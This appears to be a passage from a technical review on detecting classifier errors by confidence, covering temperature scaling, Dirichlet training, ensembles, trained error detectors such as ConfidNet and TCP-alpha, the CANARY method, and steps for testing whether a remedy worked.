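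These studies differ in what they tested. Many of the methods that Zhu and colleagues criticise act during training, including label smoothing, focal loss and mixup, which trains on blends of two images. These methods lower confidence on all examples, so correct predictions become underconfident and their confidence overlaps more with that of errors. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports the same harm on ImageNet from both calibration methods and methods for detecting unfamiliar images. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) disputes that this harm is general and argues that suitable calibration can help detect errors in some tasks. Zhu and colleagues accept that a method could improve both calibration and ranking.

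Even temperature scaling alone can change the order of predictions when there are more than two classes:

| Logits | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −10) | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| (2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.75 | 0.55 |

At $T=1$ the prediction in the lower row is more confident, because the gap between its two largest logits is wider. At $T=2$ the other prediction is more confident, because it has only one serious rival class, while the lower one has two. The two confidences are equal at a temperature of about 1.15. Raising the temperature gives more weight to the number of rival classes, and lowering it gives more weight to the gap between the two largest logits.

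Whether the flip helps depends on which prediction is wrong. If most errors are confusions between two similar classes, such as shirts and coats, a temperature above 1 moves those errors up the ranking. This may be why classifiers with fitted temperatures above 1 tended to lose AUROC in the study by Galil and colleagues, although the study did not test this explanation. Overconfident networks usually get temperatures above 1, so the average gain over all 523 classifiers is a poor predictor of how temperature scaling will affect them.

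Two predictions swap places in the ranking by confidence if they tie at any temperature between 1 and the fitted value. This could happen often with 1,000 classes and a temperature far from 1, so small effects on CIFAR-100 are compatible with larger ones on ImageNet. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because they require finely tuned logits, but this is true of an exact tie at one given temperature, not of a tie anywhere in that range.

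With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change how predictions rank by confidence. The confidence is $\sigma(d/T)$, where $d$ is the difference between the logits, so a larger difference always gives a higher confidence. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which studies networks that label images pixel by pixel, reports an AUROC of 0.722 for a dropout network both before and after scaling. The calibration error rose from 0.035 to 0.043. The network was already close to calibrated, and minimising the negative log-likelihood to fit $T$ doesn't always lower the calibration error.

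### Dirichlet training and its critics

Dirichlet networks need a new training run. Each output has the form $\alpha_c = 1 + e_c$, where $e_c \ge 0$ is the evidence for class $c$. Without any evidence, every $\alpha_c$ is 1 and the prediction is uniform. The loss that Tsiligkaridis designed for IAD has two parts. With $y$ the labelled class, and with class probabilities $p$ drawn from the network's Dirichlet distribution, the first part is

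$$\mathcal{F} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p_y)^4\big] + \sum_{j \ne y} \mathbb{E}\big[p_j^4\big]\Big)^{1/4}$$

The fourth power makes the largest error dominate. The second part penalises evidence for wrong classes:

$$\mathcal{R} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \ne y} (\alpha_j - 1)^2 \big(\psi'(\alpha_j) - \psi'(\tilde\alpha_0)\big), \qquad \tilde\alpha_0 = 1 + \sum_{j \ne y}\alpha_j$$

Here $\psi'$ is the trigamma function, which is positive and decreasing. Training minimises $\mathcal{F} + \lambda\mathcal{R}$. The weight $\lambda$ starts at zero so that the network first learns to classify, then rises to 0.5 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10.

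Suppose there are three classes and the label is class 1. The penalty $\mathcal{R}$ is 0 for outputs of (10, 1, 1), 0.54 for (10, 5, 1) and 0.69 for (2, 8, 1). The last case is an error, and training pushes the 8 down towards 1. If the network also produces little evidence for the right class, the outputs end up near (1, 1, 1). This explains why so many of IAD's errors have nearly maximum entropy.

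Correct predictions also become less confident, because each wrong class keeps an $\alpha$ of at least 1. With ten classes and no evidence for the wrong ones, the confidence is $\alpha_y/(\alpha_y + 9)$, so a confidence of 0.99 requires an $\alpha_y$ of 891. IAD's median entropy of 0.20 nats on correct Fashion-MNIST predictions corresponds to a confidence of about 0.97 and an $\alpha_y$ of about 290. Tsiligkaridis also expects a small drop in accuracy, because the uncertain region around likely errors can affect nearby examples, and suggests adjusting $\lambda$ or the power in the loss function to limit it.

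Critics object that the spread of the Dirichlet distribution does not measure what the network has failed to learn. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) summarises proofs that the usual evidential losses are lowest when the distribution shrinks to a single point. For example, EDL's squared-error loss equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the class probabilities, so for any given average the loss is lowest when the variance is zero. The first part of IAD's loss also favours a single point. Any spread that remains comes from the penalty and from when training stopped, not from how much data the network saw.

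Defenders reply that practitioners should treat the spread as a useful heuristic, not an exact measure. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* takes this position and uses an entropy penalty and early stopping to prevent the collapse. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) addresses a different weakness with a version that learns from all training examples.

The criticism matters most for someone who uses a Dirichlet network's mutual information. The entropy and confidence come from the average prediction, and a tester can check them against labels as with any other network. But they also depend on $\lambda$, so high entropy on errors may reflect the strength of the penalty, as IAD's almost unchanged AUROC on Fashion-MNIST suggests.

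### Ensembles and trained error detectors

Rabanser and Papernot also tested remedies that reorder predictions. They trained a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, and averaged the results over five runs. Ensembles of five networks reduced the excess AURC the most, but they took five times the computation of a single network. Self-adaptive training, which adjusts the labels of uncertain examples during training, needs only one network and helped slightly.

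Training an error detector takes less computation. The detector is a small network, such as ConfidNet, described earlier, that uses the features of a frozen classifier to predict how far to trust its answer. Tsiligkaridis trained similar detectors, with three dense layers, on standard and IAD networks. The table shows the AUROC with the detector and, in brackets, the gain over plain confidence.

| Test set | Standard network with detector | IAD with detector |
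|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.94 (+0.09) | 93.42 (+1.41) |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.92 (+3.70) | 93.79 (+3.25) |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 88.71 (+1.93) | 88.13 (+1.65) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 200 classes | 87.06 (+2.16) | 86.96 (+3.99) |

On the two harder sets, adding a detector to the standard network worked slightly better than combining the detector with Dirichlet training. But detectors are not reliable on all data. One of them, ConfidNet, did poorly on camera-trap images.

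One weakness of ConfidNet is its training target, the probability $p_y$ of the true class. A correct prediction with a confidence of 0.45 has a target of 0.45, and so does an error that gives the true class 0.45 and the predicted class 0.46. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *TCPα*, set the target for every correct prediction to 1 and the target for errors to

$$\frac{p_y}{\hat p + p_y + \alpha}$$

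where $\hat p$ is the confidence and $\alpha$ is a constant, unrelated to the Dirichlet outputs. This is always below $1/(2(1+\alpha))$, so the targets of correct and wrong predictions cannot overlap. With $\alpha = 1/12$, the error in the example has a target of 0.45, while the correct prediction has a target of 1.

Singh and colleagues tested the detector on a classifier that identifies 12 ragas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music, from 30-second audio clips. The classifier made only about one error for every eight correct predictions, so they put 20 errors into each training batch of 64. The detector reached an AUROC of 99.5, against 83.6 for softmax confidence and 84.7 for Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes. Rejecting the least confident 8% of predictions raised the F1 score averaged over the classes from 0.89 to 0.98.

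Part of the gain may come from the choice of $\alpha$. The false positive rate at 95% true positives was 1.6% with $\alpha = 1/12$, but 3.5% with 1/24 and 6.3% with 1/6. If the team chose $\alpha$ by its results on the test clips, the 1.6% figure is probably too optimistic. Still, all three rates are far below the 42% for softmax confidence.

The detector also failed on recordings from a different collection, where its AUROC was 62.6, compared with 80.6 for softmax confidence. Retraining only the detector on 5% of the new collection's labelled training clips raised its AUROC to 98.2. A detector therefore needs some labelled examples from the setting where people will use it.

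Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, studied networks that recognise actions by combining video with the motion between frames. The combined prediction was less confident than the prediction from one input alone more often in misclassified clips than in correctly classified ones. They penalise this drop in confidence during training and add artificial examples made by swapping features between the inputs. They report improvements of up to 9.6% in AURC over the best earlier methods. The penalty discourages a pattern that helps to reveal errors, so a natural comparison would be an ordinary network with the drop itself used as a warning.

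### CANARY and the features that softmax confidence ignores

CANARY, a method by Shin and Kim, uses the features that feed the last layer to look for errors and needs no further training. Softmax confidence is a single number computed from these features, so at any input there is one direction in which it changes fastest. A small step at right angles to that direction leaves it almost unchanged. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 768 features, softmax confidence therefore barely responds to small steps in 767 of 768 perpendicular directions.

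This argument is weaker than it sounds because it applies to every score that is a single number, including CANARY's. Shin and Kim acknowledge that it holds only for small steps and doesn't show that the ignored directions contain information about errors. Experiments are needed to show that. They found that most distances between features add little information beyond softmax confidence, because both measure how well the classes are separated. The measure that remained useful was how typical an image is of its predicted class once the main directions of variation are removed.

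CANARY works as follows:

1. Find the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and remove them. This leaves 256 dimensions for ViT-B/16.
2. For a new image, measure the distance between its remaining features and the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class.
3. Convert the distance and the softmax confidence to percentiles among correctly classified validation images. Call them $s_r$ and $s_m$, where a higher value means more typical or more confident.
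4. Rank predictions by $w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$, with the weight $w$ chosen on the validation images.

Shin and Kim tested each of five ImageNet networks under 77 conditions: 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, the natural adversarial examples described at the start, and artistic renditions. CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence on excess AURC in 382 of 385 cases, and on AUROC in 379. Its AUROC was never more than 0.0002 below that of softmax confidence. The table gives averages over the 77 conditions, with excess AURC in thousandths.

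| Network | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, CANARY | Excess AURC, softmax | Excess AURC, CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 61.4 | 56.9 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 87.5 | 78.0 |

Averaged over all coverages, CANARY lowers the error rate on accepted images by only 0.04 percentage points for ViT-B/16 but by almost one point for EfficientNet-B4. The gain was larger where softmax confidence ranked errors less well on ordinary images. Two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training showed the same pattern, with AUROC gains of 0.08 and 0.42 points. The count of 382 is therefore better evidence of how rarely CANARY does harm than of how much it helps. The weight on softmax confidence was between 0.70 and 0.95, so CANARY's ranking usually stays close to the original one.

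Other feature scores are riskier to use on their own. One based on distance to the class averages had an AUROC of 0.42 on ViT-B/16, worse than chance. CANARY takes little memory or compute to try, needing about 0.6 GB of stored features for ImageNet and about 50 microseconds per image on a desktop graphics card. But it cannot detect an error on an image that looks typical of the wrong class.

### Checking that the remedy worked

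A tester can compare the network before and after the remedy in five steps:

1. Use the same test images for both versions, with a resampling interval for the difference, and fit any temperature, weight or detector on other labelled images.
2. Report the accuracy and the number of errors of both versions, because ensembles and Dirichlet training change the predicted classes.
3. Report the entropy of correct predictions beside that of errors, and the share of correct predictions that the system now rejects. A remedy that makes the network unsure of everything also raises the entropy of errors.
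4. Recompute the calibrated reference from the new probabilities. In the 1,000-prediction example, the expected number of errors in the top group rose from 8 to 22. Comparing the 24 actual errors with the old reference would suggest that temperature scaling had achieved nothing.
5. Count the errors among the same share of most confident predictions, for example the top 80%. This count shows whether errors have moved down the ranking. It also works for scores that are not probabilities, such as CANARY's, which have no calibrated reference.

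The tester should then repeat the comparison on data from a new source, because a remedy fitted on one source can make confident errors worse on another. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one chest X-ray collection, CheXpert, and tested them on another, MIMIC-CXR. The fitted temperatures were below 1, so scaling made the predictions more confident. On the new images, confidence on wrong predictions rose in all four settings tested, while the calibration error changed little and in no consistent direction.
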